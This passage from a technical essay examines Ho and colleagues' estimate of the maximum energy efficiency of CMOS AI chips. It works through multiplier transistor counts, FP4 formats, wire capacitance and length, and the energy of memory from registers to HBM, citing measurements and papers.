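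But counting transistors overstates the energy. The noise limit on switching energy applies to each signal, and in CMOS each signal controls at least two transistors. For example, the six-transistor AND gate is a four-transistor NAND gate followed by an inverter, so its six transistors produce only two signals. The multiplier has roughly 80 signals, of which about 30 change in each multiplication.

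Ho and colleagues' figure of 30 is fair for an ideal multiplier, although it rests on two assumptions that err in opposite directions. It excludes the circuitry around the multiplier.

### The accumulator and the two-operations convention

The first thing missing is the adder for the running sum. A neural network adds up long series of products, so the sum needs many more than four bits. In *Energy Efficiency and AI Hardware* (2023), William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, describes one of the company's experimental chips, which multiplies 4-bit numbers in groups of 64. Each product has 8 bits, the sum of 64 products has 14, and the chip adds that to a 24-bit running sum.

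If every multiplier had its own 24-bit accumulator, the accumulator would take 24 full adders, or 672 transistors, nearly twice as many as the multiplier. Sharing one accumulator among 64 multipliers takes far fewer transistors per product. A tree of adders that sums the 64 products in pairs, then sums the results in pairs, and so on, needs about 560 full adders, or about 245 transistors per product. The 24-bit addition happens once per group and adds about ten more per product. A complete multiply-accumulate therefore takes about 620 transistors.

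However, chip makers count it as two operations, so the figure per operation is half of 620, or 310. The original estimate of 300 is therefore about right for integers, because the missing adder and the counting convention almost exactly cancel.

Adding floating-point products takes more transistors, because products with different exponents must be aligned first and the adder must be wide enough for both the largest and the smallest product. In *MX-like Tensor Core for LLM Inference with NPU Integration*, Zhao, Ao and colleagues (2026) give formulas for this width in a unit that adds four products at a time. The width is 11 bits for FP4, 39 bits for FP8 with four exponent bits, and 67 bits for FP8 with five. In the circuits they generated for a 28-nanometre process, the accumulator was the largest part for each of the five formats whose area they broke down, taking up 39% to 66% of the total.

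### What a real FP4 number needs

The usual FP4 format has a sign bit, two exponent bits and one mantissa bit. Including the implicit leading 1, the part to multiply is two bits long. Multiplying two of these parts takes four AND gates and two half adders, or 48 transistors, but the circuit must also add the exponents and shift the product accordingly.

FP4 numbers can also be multiplied as integers. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Inference* (2026), which proposes a rival 4-bit format, explains that hardware for Nvidia's version of FP4 first converts each number into a 5-bit integer. FP4 can represent the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Doubling them gives whole numbers no larger than 12, which fit in four bits plus a sign. The multiplier is then the same 4-by-4 circuit that Ho and colleagues counted, so their choice of an integer multiplier does little to make their estimate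 less accurate.

FP4's 16 values are too few to cover the range of numbers in a neural network, so a block of numbers shares a scale factor. In NVFP4, Nvidia's version, 16 numbers share an 8-bit scale factor, which brings the storage per number to 4.5 bits. MXFP4, an industry standard, uses blocks of 32 and restricts the scale factor to powers of two, which a circuit can apply by shifting bits. NVFP4's scale factor needs its own multiplier. *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026) estimates from a production design that a scale factor like NVFP4's adds 21.3% to the area of the arithmetic logic and 12.6% to that of the whole matrix unit.

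The extra energy depends on how many products share one scaling step. Nvidia's experimental chip applies the scale once for every 64 products, and the extra energy was 0.8%, according to Dally (2024) in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*. Zhao and colleagues apply it once for every four products, and the scale format that used the most power added 20.8% to system power at FP4. Even the higher figure is small compared with a 100-fold range.

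### Control and other overhead

Ho and colleagues base their tenfold overhead on the H100. At 1.83 gigahertz, its dense FP16 rate comes to about 541,000 operations per clock cycle, so its 80 billion transistors work out at

80×10^9 ÷ 541,000 ≈ 148,000

transistors per FP16 operation. They guess that at least a third of these serve FP16 arithmetic, which leaves about 49,000. A bare 16-bit multiplier would need 16 × 300, or 4,800, so the overhead is roughly tenfold.

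This check has two problems. The 49,000 transistors are per operation, but chipmakers count a multiply-accumulate, which uses one multiplier, as two operations. That makes 99,000 transistors per multiplier, about twenty times the bare minimum, although the adder accounts for some of them.

The more serious problem is that a transistor count includes idle transistors, which use almost no energy. For example, Nvidia's B300 has over 50% more FP4 throughput than the otherwise similar B200 because Nvidia replaced many of the 64-bit arithmetic units with 4-bit and 6-bit ones, according to the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. Those 64-bit units took up space on the B200 but did not switch during AI work.

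Energy per instruction is better evidence. According to Dally, fetching and decoding one of Nvidia's 16-bit instructions and fetching its inputs uses about 30 picojoules when scaled to a 45-nanometre process, however much arithmetic the instruction does.

| Instruction | Operations | Energy of the arithmetic | Overhead as a share of the total | Total energy per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One multiply-add | 2 | 1.5 pJ | 95% | 15.8 pJ |
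| Dot product of four pairs | 8 | 6 pJ | 83% | 4.5 pJ |
| Product of two 4×4 matrices | 128 | 110 pJ | 21% | 1.1 pJ |

(Dally's slides put the overhead at 2,000%, 500% and 22%. The first two percentages are relative to the arithmetic, while the third appears to be relative to the total.)

Moving from single multiply-adds to matrix instructions cut the energy per operation by a factor of 14 without reducing the energy used by the arithmetic itself. Instruction overhead on the GPUs Nvidia now ships is about 11%, according to Dally (2026) in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, a lecture in Singapore. So instruction handling need not add much to the count. General-purpose processors have far more overhead. Dally cites one that used 250 picojoules on an instruction to do a 16-bit addition that itself needed 0.032 picojoule.

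Keeping the overhead low gets harder as numbers get shorter. If the arithmetic in the matrix instruction used one-sixteenth of the energy and the overhead stayed at 30 picojoules, overhead would rise back to about 81% of the total. Designers can avoid this by making each instruction do more operations, but larger blocks of arithmetic suit fewer programs.

Supporting several formats also uses energy. *Adaptive Block-Scaled Data Types* (2026) compares a multiply-accumulate unit that handles only NVFP4 with a mixed-format version. The NVFP4-only unit did 1,488 billion operations per second per watt, and the mixed-format unit did 1,111 billion, or 25% fewer.

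Another way to check the count is to divide the measured energy of an operation by the estimated energy of one transistor switch. With half its inputs set to zero, Nvidia's experimental chip did up to 95.6×10^12 four-bit operations per joule at 0.46 volts, or 10.5 femtojoules per operation. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* calculates a gate capacitance of about 64 attofarads (6.4×10^-17 farad) for a state-of-the-art transistor. Such a transistor would dissipate about 14 attojoules per switch at 0.46 volts, so one operation used as much energy as about 770 switches. The comparison is rough because the chip used an older type of transistor and because the 770 includes energy for wires, registers and on-chip memory.

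The same paper puts the logic energy of the most efficient 8-bit multiply-accumulate at about 0.1 picojoule, compared with 30 to 50 attojoules for a switch at normal voltage. The multiply-accumulate therefore uses as much energy as 2,000 to 3,300 switches, again including wiring. This covers two operations at 8 bits, so one 4-bit operation would be equivalent to several hundred switches.

General-purpose AI chips are closer to the top of the range. Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 generation, has 336 billion transistors (Mujtaba 2026, *NVIDIA Rubin GPUs Bring 10x Increase in Agentic AI Performance Versus Blackwell*). If it ran at the H100's clock speed, it would have about 17,600 transistors per dense FP4 operation. At 10% activity, about 1,760 of them would switch.

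The middle of the range therefore looks reasonable for a very lean specialised chip. Engineers would have to remove nearly everything except the multipliers to get down to 30, and it is hard to see how the resulting chip could run a neural network.

### Whether energy grows with the square of the width

Ho and colleagues use the square rule to convert their ceiling of 4.7×10^15 FP4 operations per joule to 2.9×10^14 for FP16, so they can compare it with the H100, which has no FP4 arithmetic.

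The rule approximately holds for an integer multiplier. The long-multiplication circuit for n-bit numbers has n² AND gates, n(n − 2) full adders and n half adders, for a total of 34n² − 44n transistors. Going from 4 to 16 bits raises the count from 368 to 8,000, a factor of 22.

Floating-point multipliers grow more steeply with the length of the number, because their size depends only on the significant bits. FP16 has 11 significant bits, counting the implicit one, and FP4 has two. By the same formula, the multipliers need about 3,600 and 48 transistors, a ratio of 76.

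But the circuit also has parts other than the multiplier, such as wires and registers, that grow more slowly. Dally says in the lecture that each halving from FP32 to FP8 saved a factor of four and that the step to FP4 saved "almost 4x". Three full factors of four would make 64, but Dally puts the total gain at 32.

Published speeds show even smaller gains. NVIDIA's datasheet rates Rubin at 4 petaFLOPS (4×10^15 operations per second) for BF16, a 16-bit format with a shorter mantissa than FP16, 17.5 petaFLOPS for FP8 and 35 for FP4. These are dense rates; NVIDIA also lists 50 petaFLOPS for FP4, but that figure assumes sparsity. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) measured the B200, the generation between the H100 and Rubin.

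| | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square rule | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| H100 | 1 | 2 | not supported |
| B200 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Rubin | 1 | 4.4 | 8.75 |

This table is not a direct measure of energy, because designers choose how much of a chip to give to each format. Rubin's gain from BF16 to FP8 is larger than the rule allows, probably because Nvidia gave BF16 relatively little of the chip. A clearer example is Rubin's rate for 8-bit integers, 0.25×10^15 operations per second, which is one-seventieth of its FP8 rate even though integer arithmetic is no harder. On a workstation chip from the previous generation, the two rates are equal, according to *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026).

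Going from 8 to 4 bits exactly doubles the number of multiplications on both the B200 and Rubin, apparently because the wiring limits how many numbers can be delivered. The same 256 wires can deliver 32 eight-bit numbers or 64 four-bit ones, so a fourfold gain would need twice as many wires. *INT v.s. FP* (2025), which compares integer and floating-point formats, assumes the same doubling in its model chip to match the communication bandwidth.

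Chips should be compared by the energy they use for the same work, because power also depends on speed. Nvidia's experimental chip provides the best measurement. At 0.46 volts it did 39.1×10^12 eight-bit integer operations per joule, and 91.1×10^12 or 95.6×10^12 four-bit ones, depending on how it scaled the numbers. Zhao and colleagues simulated a matrix unit with its local memory at a constant speed, and it drew 64.5 milliwatts in FP8 and 38.3 in FP4. *INT v.s. FP* calculated energy from the number of logic gates.

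| Comparison | Energy of an 8-bit operation relative to a 4-bit one |
|---|---|
| Square rule | 4 |
| Nvidia's experimental chip, integers | 2.3 to 2.4 |
| Zhao and colleagues, floating point | 1.7 |
| *INT v.s. FP*, floating point | 1.8 |
| *INT v.s. FP*, integers | 1.9 |

The gate model leaves out wires and registers but still gives less than half the gain that the rule predicts, so data movement cannot be the whole explanation. By the model's formulas, going from FP8 to FP4 shrinks the multiplier by a factor of 4, the circuit that lines up the products by 3.3, the adder by 2.4 and the exponent logic by 2. The final accumulator stays the same size because it holds a 32-bit number in both cases. Only 16 multipliers share it in the FP4 design, compared with 32 in the FP8 design, so the accumulator's energy per product doubles.

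The measured ratios also limit how much of a chip's energy can grow with the square of the bit width. For Nvidia's experimental chip, a ratio of 2.33 means that this part is 44% of the energy per operation at 4 bits if the rest is fixed, or 17% if the rest grows in proportion to width.

If efficiency fell less steeply with increasing precision, the FP16 ceiling would be higher for any given FP4 ceiling. Dividing 4.7×10^15 FP4 operations per joule by Rubin's ratio of 8.75 would give 5.4×10^14 FP16 operations per joule, and dividing by 2.33 twice would give 8.7×10^14. These ceilings would be about 380 and 610 times the H100's efficiency, compared with the factor of 207 that Ho and colleagues report.

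That is right only if the FP4 ceiling already includes the energy that doesn't shrink with bit width. If the switch count leaves out accumulators, scaling and control, adding their energy would lower the FP4 ceiling substantially but hardly change the FP16 one, because a 16-bit multiplier uses much more energy than a 4-bit one.

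## The energy spent charging wires

Every signal inside a multiplier reaches the next gate through a metal wire, and the wire takes up charge just as the gate does. Ho and colleagues write the energy this uses in one operation as

E = C × L × N × V²,

where C is the capacitance per unit length, L the average length of a wire, N the number of wires an operation charges, and V the supply voltage. This is the CV² of the inverter again, with the capacitance split into three factors.

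### Why wires came to rival transistors

A transistor's capacitance falls as the transistor shrinks, but a wire's capacitance per unit length hardly changes. For example, a wire with a square cross-section of width w might have other metal at a distance w on all four sides. Each face and the metal opposite it form a parallel-plate capacitor, whose capacitance per unit length is the permittivity of the insulator times the width of the face divided by the gap. The width and the gap are both w, so they cancel, and shrinking them together doesn't change the capacitance. With silicon dioxide as the insulator, each face contributes about 0.35 picofarads per centimetre, and the four together contribute 1.4. The electric field at the corners adds some more, which also doesn't depend on w, and brings the total close to the 2 picofarads per centimetre of real chips.

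Two picofarads per centimetre is 200 attofarads per micrometre, so a third of a micrometre of wire has about as much capacitance as the 64-attofarad gate of a state-of-the-art transistor. Miller (2016) notes in *Attojoule Optoelectronics for Low-Energy Information Processing and Communications* that the transistors in a logic gate have about the same capacitance as a wire to another logic gate close by. Nearly every signal travels at least that far and most travel further, so Miller concludes that most of the dynamic energy in electronics goes into communication.

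Short wires shrink along with the gates they connect, but the wires that cross a chip do not, because chips have stayed roughly the same size. There are also more of these long wires, because the number of transistors on a chip has grown enormously. A modern chip contains kilometres of wiring. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) cites figures from Google's chip designers for the change between the 45-nanometre and 7-nanometre generations. The energy used by arithmetic fell by a factor of 2.1 to 4.3, while the energy needed to drive a given length of wire fell by less than a factor of two.

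### How much of a chip's power goes into wires

*Interconnect-Power Dissipation in a Microprocessor* (Magen, Kolodny and colleagues, 2004) is the standard measurement. They studied an Intel processor with 77 million transistors, made in a 130-nanometre process and designed to save power. They took the length and capacitance of every wire in the core from the layout, and estimated how often each signal switched in 32 demanding test programs. Their power estimates came within 5% of measurements on the finished chip.

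Wires accounted for just over 50% of the dynamic power, transistor gates for 34%, and the transistors' other capacitance for the rest. This breakdown excludes the second-level cache, which used very little dynamic power, and the grid that distributes the clock across the chip. Over 90% of the wire power went to 10% of the wires. The wire power was split about equally between local wires, which stay inside one functional block, and global wires, which run between blocks.

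Newer figures also suggest that wires use a large share of the energy, but they are less detailed than Magen and colleagues' wire-by-wire count. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* puts the share at up to roughly half. He (2026), in *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?*, writes that the wires in a modern phone chip routinely use more energy than the gates.

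One measurement on a graphics processor seems at first to contradict them. In *Measuring and Modeling On-Chip Interconnect Power on Real Hardware*, Adhinarayanan, Paul and colleagues (2016) ran two programs on a 28-nanometre AMD chip. Both did the same work and read the same amount of data from the same quarter of the cache, but in one the data travelled an estimated 10.5 millimetres further. That program used 5% more dynamic power. They used this difference to build a model, which they applied to 22 real programs. Data movement took an estimated 5.6% of dynamic power on average and 14% at most. For the same chip shrunk to 7 nanometres, they projected an average of 8.9% and a maximum of 22%.

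These percentages are lower because they cover only the long links between registers, caches and memory controllers. They leave out the wires inside the arithmetic units and the rest of the logic, which Magen and colleagues included. The percentages also varied a lot between programs. Programs that did heavy arithmetic on data small enough to stay in the registers used almost no energy on the long links.

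### Capacitance per unit length

Wire capacitance has long stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre. Ho and colleagues found no meaningful change in the industry's roadmaps from 2007 to 2022, and the 2022 roadmap projected none for the following 15 years.

The most obvious way to lower a wire's capacitance is to surround it with an insulator that has a lower dielectric constant. Capacitance is proportional to this constant, which is about 4 for silicon dioxide and 1 for empty space, so even a vacuum around every wire would cut capacitance by at most a factor of four. Materials with low constants also tend to be too brittle to survive manufacturing.

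Changing the shape of the wires helps less, because a narrower wire has only slightly less capacitance and much more resistance, which slows its signals. Moving wires apart works better. Magen and colleagues calculated that wider gaps could cut the capacitance of a wire in the upper layers of their chip by up to 40%, with most of the reduction coming from the first increases in spacing. But wider gaps take up area, which makes other wires longer, so designers reserve them for the wires that switch most. *Power Saving in CMOS Processors by Optimal Wire Spacing* (2008) shows that the best arrangement gives every wire equal capacitance density on its two sides, after weighting each side by how often the signals switch. When Magen and colleagues changed their layout software to give the most power-hungry wires more space and shorter routes, the dynamic power of their test blocks fell by 14% on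 average.

Ho and colleagues use a range of 2×10^-11 to 2×10^-10 farads per metre, where the upper end is today's value and the lower end is one-tenth of it. They describe the tenfold improvement as optimistic, and it is more than their argument supports. A vacuum would reduce the capacitance by a factor of four and wide spacing by another factor of 1.7, which is less than a factor of seven in total, and no one could build a chip that way.

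The optimism affects the central estimate as well as the extreme. The middle of the range on a logarithmic scale is 0.63 picofarads per centimetre, about a third of today's value. If the roadmap is right and capacitance does not fall, this factor alone will make the wire energy 3.2 times the middle estimate.

### From gate width to wire length

To estimate L, Ho and colleagues start with the smallest transistor anyone might build and assume that wires shrink in proportion. Published estimates of the minimum width of a transistor's gate range from 0.5 nanometres (about the size of the repeating unit in a silicon crystal) to 3 nanometres. A whole transistor is typically about five times as wide as its gate, so the smallest transistor would be 2.5 to 15 nanometres wide.

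They then need the ratio of wire length to transistor size, which they infer from the H100. Suppose that all of the chip's power goes into charging wires and that a share α of its transistors switch in each clock cycle, each charging a wire of length L. The energy per cycle is the power divided by the clock frequency, so

α × C × L × N × V² = 700 W ÷ 1.83 GHz ≈ 3.8×10^-7 J,

where N now stands for the number of transistors on the chip. With C at 2 picofarads per centimetre, N at 80 billion and V at 1 volt, L comes to 24 nanometres divided by α. An activity factor of 10% makes that 240 nanometres of wire per active transistor.

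The paper prints N as 8×10^11, which is ten times too high, but its answer matches N = 8×10^10. It also has V where the formula should have V², which makes no difference at 1 volt.

Two of the assumptions behind the 240 nanometres matter more than these slips. The H100's 700 watts also has to power its transistors and memory, so the calculation overstates the wire length. If wires use half the power, as they did in Magen and colleagues' processor, L falls to 120 nanometres. But present-day chips run at about 0.7 volts, which is lower than the calculation assumes, so the same energy charges about twice as much wire and L rises back to 245 nanometres. The two corrections roughly cancel, but the result is still inversely proportional to an activity factor that nobody has measured for this chip.

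This estimate is consistent with a rough check of the layout. The H100's 814-square-millimetre die has about 10,000 square nanometres per transistor, so neighbouring transistors are about 100 nanometres apart. A typical wire would then reach two or three transistors away.

The 240 nanometres is five times the gate pitch, the distance from one transistor gate to the next, which is 48 nanometres in the "3 nm" generation. Ho and colleagues assume that this ratio will stay the same. According to the roadmap, the gate pitch will fall only to 38 nanometres by 2037, so the upper end of their range for L is 190 nanometres. The lower end, based on the 2.5-nanometre transistor, is 12.5 nanometres.

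The lower end is very hard to believe. A pitch of 2.5 nanometres is about five repeating units of the silicon crystal, and would have to fit a gate, an electrical contact and the insulation between them. Even the middle of the range, 49 nanometres, requires a pitch of about 10 nanometres, a quarter of what the roadmap projects.

### One wire for every switch

Ho and colleagues assume that each transistor switch charges at least one wire, so they reuse the switching term's range of 30 to 3,000 for N.

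This is a reasonable count of wires for a bare multiplier, which has about 30 signals that change in each multiplication. But the energy depends on the product of L and N, the total length of wire that an operation charges. The 240 nanometres is a length per switching transistor. A signal that drives two or more transistors has a wire at least twice that long, so counting signals instead of transistors would require a larger L to give the same total length.

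The formula also omits repeaters, amplifiers that designers place along a long wire to keep its signal fast. *Beyond-CMOS Device Benchmarking for Boolean and Non-Boolean Logic Applications* (2017) notes that more than half of the logic cells on a chip may be repeaters, and gives a formula for the energy of a wire that has them. For ordinary transistors with repeaters spaced for the highest speed, the extra factor is

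1 + √(0.4/0.7) ≈ 1.76.

A slower chip could use fewer and smaller repeaters, and the shortest wires need none, so this correction should add at most 1.76.

On the other hand, the wire term overlaps with the switching term. The noise limit applies to all the energy a signal stores, including the energy on its wire. At the middle values, one wire uses 45 kT and one transistor switch uses 42 kT. Their total of 87 kT exceeds the 63 kT that the example chip needed for reliability, so adding them counts some of the energy twice. This overcounts by at most a factor of two.

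With the voltage at the middle of its range, about 0.24 volts, the four factors give

6.3×10^-11 F/m × 4.9×10^-8 m × 300 × (0.245 V)² ≈ 5.5×10^-17 J,

or 1.8×10^16 operations per joule if wires were the only cost. That is almost exactly what the switching term allows on its own. Taking the low or high ends of all four ranges gives anything from 2.4×10^13 to 1.3×10^19, which differs somewhat from the range the paper prints.

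The middle value depends heavily on progress that is not in the roadmap. With today's capacitance and the 190-nanometre wires projected for 2037, and everything else unchanged, the wire energy is twelve times higher and wires alone limit the chip to about 1.5×10^15 operations per joule.

### Whether one arithmetic unit can represent a chip

The minimum wire length covers only the wires inside an arithmetic unit. In Magen and colleagues' processor, local wires used only half of the wire energy, so a model with local wires alone would have left out the other half.

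Circuit designers have a general way to estimate how many long wires a chip needs. In the 1960s E. F. Rent, an engineer at IBM, noticed a regularity in how many connections lead out of a block of logic. If the block contains g gates, the number of connections T is roughly

T = t × g^p,

where t is the average number of connections on a single gate and p, the Rent exponent, is typically between 0.5 and 0.75 for logic. Doubling the size of a block therefore less than doubles the number of wires that leave it, because many of the wires stay inside.

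The rule also says something about length. Divide a chip of G gates into blocks of g gates each. There are G/g blocks, each has about g^p wires crossing its edge, and those wires are about √g gate widths long. Their total length is proportional to

(G/g) × g^p × √g = G × g^(p − ½).

If p is above one-half, this grows with g, so the longest wires account for most of the total wire length even though they are few. Magen and colleagues' data fit this pattern. There were about a fifth as many wires at 1,000 micrometres as at 100, but each was ten times as long, so their combined length was about twice as great.

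The average wire length, measured in gate widths, then grows as G^(p − ½). Going from a multiplier of about 100 gates to a chip of 10^10 gates makes the average wire 16 times longer if p is 0.65, but only 2.5 times longer if p is 0.55. *Improved Model for Wire-Length Estimation in Stochastic Wiring Distribution* (2015) describes how chip makers estimate the distribution of wire lengths in a planned chip from earlier generations, then choose the width and spacing of the wires in each metal layer to suit.

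For small blocks, a rule of thumb is enough. University of Cambridge's *Typical Numerical Values*, a page of lecture notes, takes the average wire length as 0.3 times the side of the block, which is 5.2 micrometres for 1,000 gates of 0.3 square micrometres each. For gates of four transistors packed as densely as on the H100, the same rule gives 1.9 micrometres per gate, or about 480 nanometres per transistor. This is twice Ho and colleagues' figure for the H100, which is decent agreement for such crude methods.

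The estimate of L is less affected by this problem than the paper's description suggests, because the ratio of five comes from the power of a whole H100 and so already includes the wires that cross the die. But the ratio doesn't account for future increases in transistor count. If chips had a hundred times as many transistors, a Rent exponent of 0.65 would double the average wire length relative to the gate pitch. The ratio also depends on the H100 using numbers many times after each trip across the chip. A program that reused them less would charge more wire per operation.

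Matrix multiplication is the favourable case because the arithmetic units can form a grid in which each passes numbers only to its neighbours. The number of connections leaving a block then grows with the length of its edge, which corresponds to a Rent exponent of one-half, the value at which long wires stop dominating. *A Lightweight High-Throughput Collective-Capable NoC for Large-Scale ML Accelerators* (2026) estimated the energy of matrix multiplication on grids of processors of various sizes, and computation used most of the energy at every size. Hardware that sends one number to many processors at once improved efficiency by a factor of up to 1.17, with the largest gain on the biggest grid, 256 by 256.

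Small test chips avoid this problem, which makes them look misleadingly efficient. Nvidia's experimental chip measures only 0.43 by 0.36 millimetres, according to Dally, so no number on it has to travel even a millimetre.

### Stacking dies

Stacking a circuit on two layers of silicon also shortens its wires. Each layer has half the area, so horizontal distances shrink by a factor of √2, or 29%. Four layers would halve them. Ho and colleagues' definition of CMOS does not rule out stacking.

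Huawei began folding circuits across two layers in 2026 with a phone chip, the Kirin 2026, whose layers are joined by 50 million vertical connections spaced 1.5 micrometres apart. According to He, who works for Huawei, wires on the folded paths became 20% shorter in typical cores and up to 70% shorter on some critical paths. In one block, the clock wiring shrank by 28%, close to the reduction expected from geometry, and the number of amplifiers along it fell from 43,600 to 19,000.

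The chip's AI processor used 66% less power than its predecessor at the same speed, but shorter wires explain only a small part of that. The second layer made room for more cores, so each could run more slowly, at 0.55 volts instead of 0.85. Switching energy is proportional to the square of voltage, so the lower voltage accounts for a 58% reduction. Everything else, including the shorter wires, cut the remaining power by about 19%.

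Stacking could therefore reduce L by perhaps a factor of two over a few generations. A much larger reduction would take dozens of layers, and heat from the inner layers would have to escape through the others.

### Moving a number one millimetre

Engineers usually express wire energy per bit and per millimetre. At 0.7 volts, a millimetre of wire with a capacitance of 0.2 picofarads dissipates CV², or 98 femtojoules, when it charges and discharges once. Sending random data dissipates an average of a quarter of that per bit, or about 25 femtojoules before counting repeaters, because a random bit differs from the one before it half the time and each change dissipates only ½CV².

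This difference in counting probably explains much of the spread in published figures, including the gap between two of Dally's own. His 2023 slides give about 100 femtojoules. *On the Model of Computation* (Dally and Vishkin, 2022) gives 1.9 picojoules for moving two 32-bit numbers one millimetre, or 30 femtojoules per bit.

| Estimate | Femtojoules per bit per millimetre |
|---|---|
| Capacitance alone at 0.7 V, full cycle for every bit | 98 |
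| Capacitance alone at 0.7 V, random data | 25 |
| Dally, 2023 | about 100 |
| Dally and Vishkin, 2022 | 30 |
| Miller, from 600 fJ for a wire of about 1 cm | 60 |
| Wilson, Fojtik and colleagues, special low-energy link | 23 |

The link in the last row, which Nvidia engineers built in a 16-nanometre process, saves energy by stacking two sets of wires between the supply and ground. Each set swings through half the voltage, and the charge that leaves the upper set feeds the lower one. Halving the voltage cuts the energy for the same wire to a quarter. Long wires can run at a lower voltage than the logic at either end, so using a single V for the whole chip somewhat overestimates the energy they need.

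It is less clear whether energy grows in strict proportion to distance. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) cites studies in which energy grows as distance raised to a power between 1 and 3, because of repeaters and other overhead. Adhinarayanan and colleagues found that energy grew linearly with distance on the AMD chip they measured.

Multiplication takes little energy by comparison. Manohararajah and Thangarasa, who work at the chip company Exstill, laid out an FP8 multiply-accumulate circuit in a 5-nanometre-class process and simulated every gate on data from a real neural network. Each multiply-accumulate used 246 femtojoules. Moving one of its two 8-bit inputs a millimetre takes 800 femtojoules at Dally's higher figure and 240 at the lower, or about one to three times the energy of the multiply-accumulate. Moving an input more than about a millimetre therefore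 takes more energy than the multiply-accumulate itself.

The same holds for 4-bit numbers. A multiply-accumulate on Nvidia's experimental chip used about 21 femtojoules at 0.46 volts. Moving a random 4-bit number one millimetre on ordinary wires at that voltage would take 42 femtojoules, as much as two multiply-accumulates. Dally estimates that sending a bit across a full-size GPU die and back, a distance of 48 millimetres, takes 4.8 picojoules, about the same energy as fetching the bit from DRAM.

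The imbalance is much larger at the ceiling. With the middle values of L and N, one operation charges 300 wires of 49 nanometres each, a total of about 15 micrometres. Sending a random 4-bit number one millimetre is equivalent to charging and discharging one wire a millimetre long, nearly 70 times that total. The chip would have to use the number in about 70 operations before the energy of delivering it, per operation, fell to the energy of charging the wires in the arithmetic.

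## The energy spent fetching numbers from memory

The weights of a large neural network, the numbers it learned in training, fill gigabytes. Most are stored in memory chips beside the processor, and fetching one takes far more energy than multiplying it because the fetch charges far more wire. A processor can therefore be efficient only if it spreads the energy of each fetch over many operations.

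### From registers to stacked DRAM

A processor keeps the numbers it is working on in registers, small groups of storage cells right next to the multipliers. SRAM (static random-access memory) is further away. It holds each bit in a loop of transistors, usually six, and takes up much of a modern die. DRAM stores a bit as charge on a tiny capacitor. It fits far more bits into each square millimetre than SRAM does, but it sits on separate chips. AI processors mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of DRAM dies connected by vertical wires through the silicon.

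To read data, DRAM first activates a row, which connects each cell in it to a separate long wire. Amplifiers detect the slight change in voltage on each wire and hold the whole row's data. The memory then sends the requested bits across the die, down the stack and out to the processor. It must also refresh every cell at regular intervals, for example every 32 milliseconds, because the capacitors that store the bits leak charge. *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports that in tests of 36 chips of an older generation, HBM2, reading drew 3.1 times as much current as refreshing.

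Most of the energy goes into moving the data. Adiletta, Wei and Brooks (2026), in *RPU*, cite a breakdown for programs that read long runs of data in order, in which wires inside the stack use 74% of the energy, the interface to the processor 14%, and row activation 12%. They put the horizontal wires at 0.2 picojoules per bit per millimetre, which equals CV² for a capacitance of 0.2 picofarads per millimetre at 1 volt.

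Chip designers have long known about this imbalance from a table that Mark Horowitz, an engineer at Stanford, published in 2014. Google's engineers updated the table in a 2021 paper on their TPUv4i chip. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* gives figures from both versions.

| Energy | Horowitz, 45 nm | TPUv4i paper, 7 nm |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit integer addition | 0.1 pJ | 0.03 pJ |
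| 32-bit floating-point multiplication | 3.7 pJ | 1.31 pJ |
| 64 bits from ordinary DRAM | 1,300 to 2,600 pJ | 1,300 pJ |
| 64 bits from graphics DRAM (GDDR6) | not listed | 350 to 480 pJ |
| 64 bits from HBM | not listed | 250 to 450 pJ |

Arithmetic became about three times more efficient, while ordinary DRAM's efficiency barely changed. HBM used less energy, at 3.9 to 7.0 picojoules per bit compared with 20 for ordinary DRAM, because it sits close to the processor.

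Efficiency seems to have improved little since then. Olgun and colleagues measured the memory power of three Nvidia H200s, which use the HBM3E generation. The memory averaged 248 watts while the chips read 4.52 terabytes per second, or 6.9 picojoules per bit. Their model of HBM4, the generation that entered use in 2026, gives 6.7 picojoules per bit at full speed.

Other figures are about half as high. Adiletta and colleagues cite 3.44 picojoules per bit for HBM3E. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) gives a ballpark of 40 watts for an HBM4 stack delivering 1,638 gigabytes per second, or 3.1 picojoules per bit. Part of the gap may be because the H200's power reading covers some things that a model of the memory alone does not. Ho and colleagues list 5 picojoules per bit for DRAM, which is a fair middle value.

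*LLMET* (2026) gives an energy of 0.5 picojoules per bit for 40 megabytes of on-chip SRAM in a 7-nanometre process. In a 3-nanometre process, it gives 0.9 picojoules per bit for 128 megabytes and 2.4 for a gigabyte. Eight times the capacity takes 2.6 times the energy per bit, which is close to the square root of eight (2.8). This would be expected if most of the energy goes into wires that span the memory, since their length grows with the square root of the memory's area.

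Registers use very little energy by comparison. Sending a random bit along 50 micrometres of wire uses about 1.3 femtojoules at 0.7 volts. Nvidia's experimental chip used about 21 femtojoules for an entire 4-bit multiply-accumulate, so if it reads both inputs (8 bits in total) from registers every time, the registers use at most 2.6 femtojoules per bit.

| Memory | Energy per bit | Basis |
|---|---|---|
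| Register beside a multiplier | 0.001 to 0.003 pJ | Estimated from wires and Nvidia's experimental chip |
| 40 MB of SRAM, 7 nm | 0.5 pJ | *LLMET* |
| 128 MB of SRAM, 3 nm | 0.9 pJ | *LLMET* |
| 1 GB of SRAM, 3 nm | 2.4 pJ | *LLMET* |
| HBM3E | 3.4 to 6.9 pJ | Adiletta and colleagues; Olgun and colleagues |
| HBM4 | 3.1 to 6.7 pJ | Ma and Patterson; Olgun and colleagues |
| Low-power DRAM module (LPDDR5) | 7 pJ | Ma and Patterson |
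| Ordinary server DRAM module (DDR5) | 29 pJ | Ma and Patterson |

### What the ceiling leaves out

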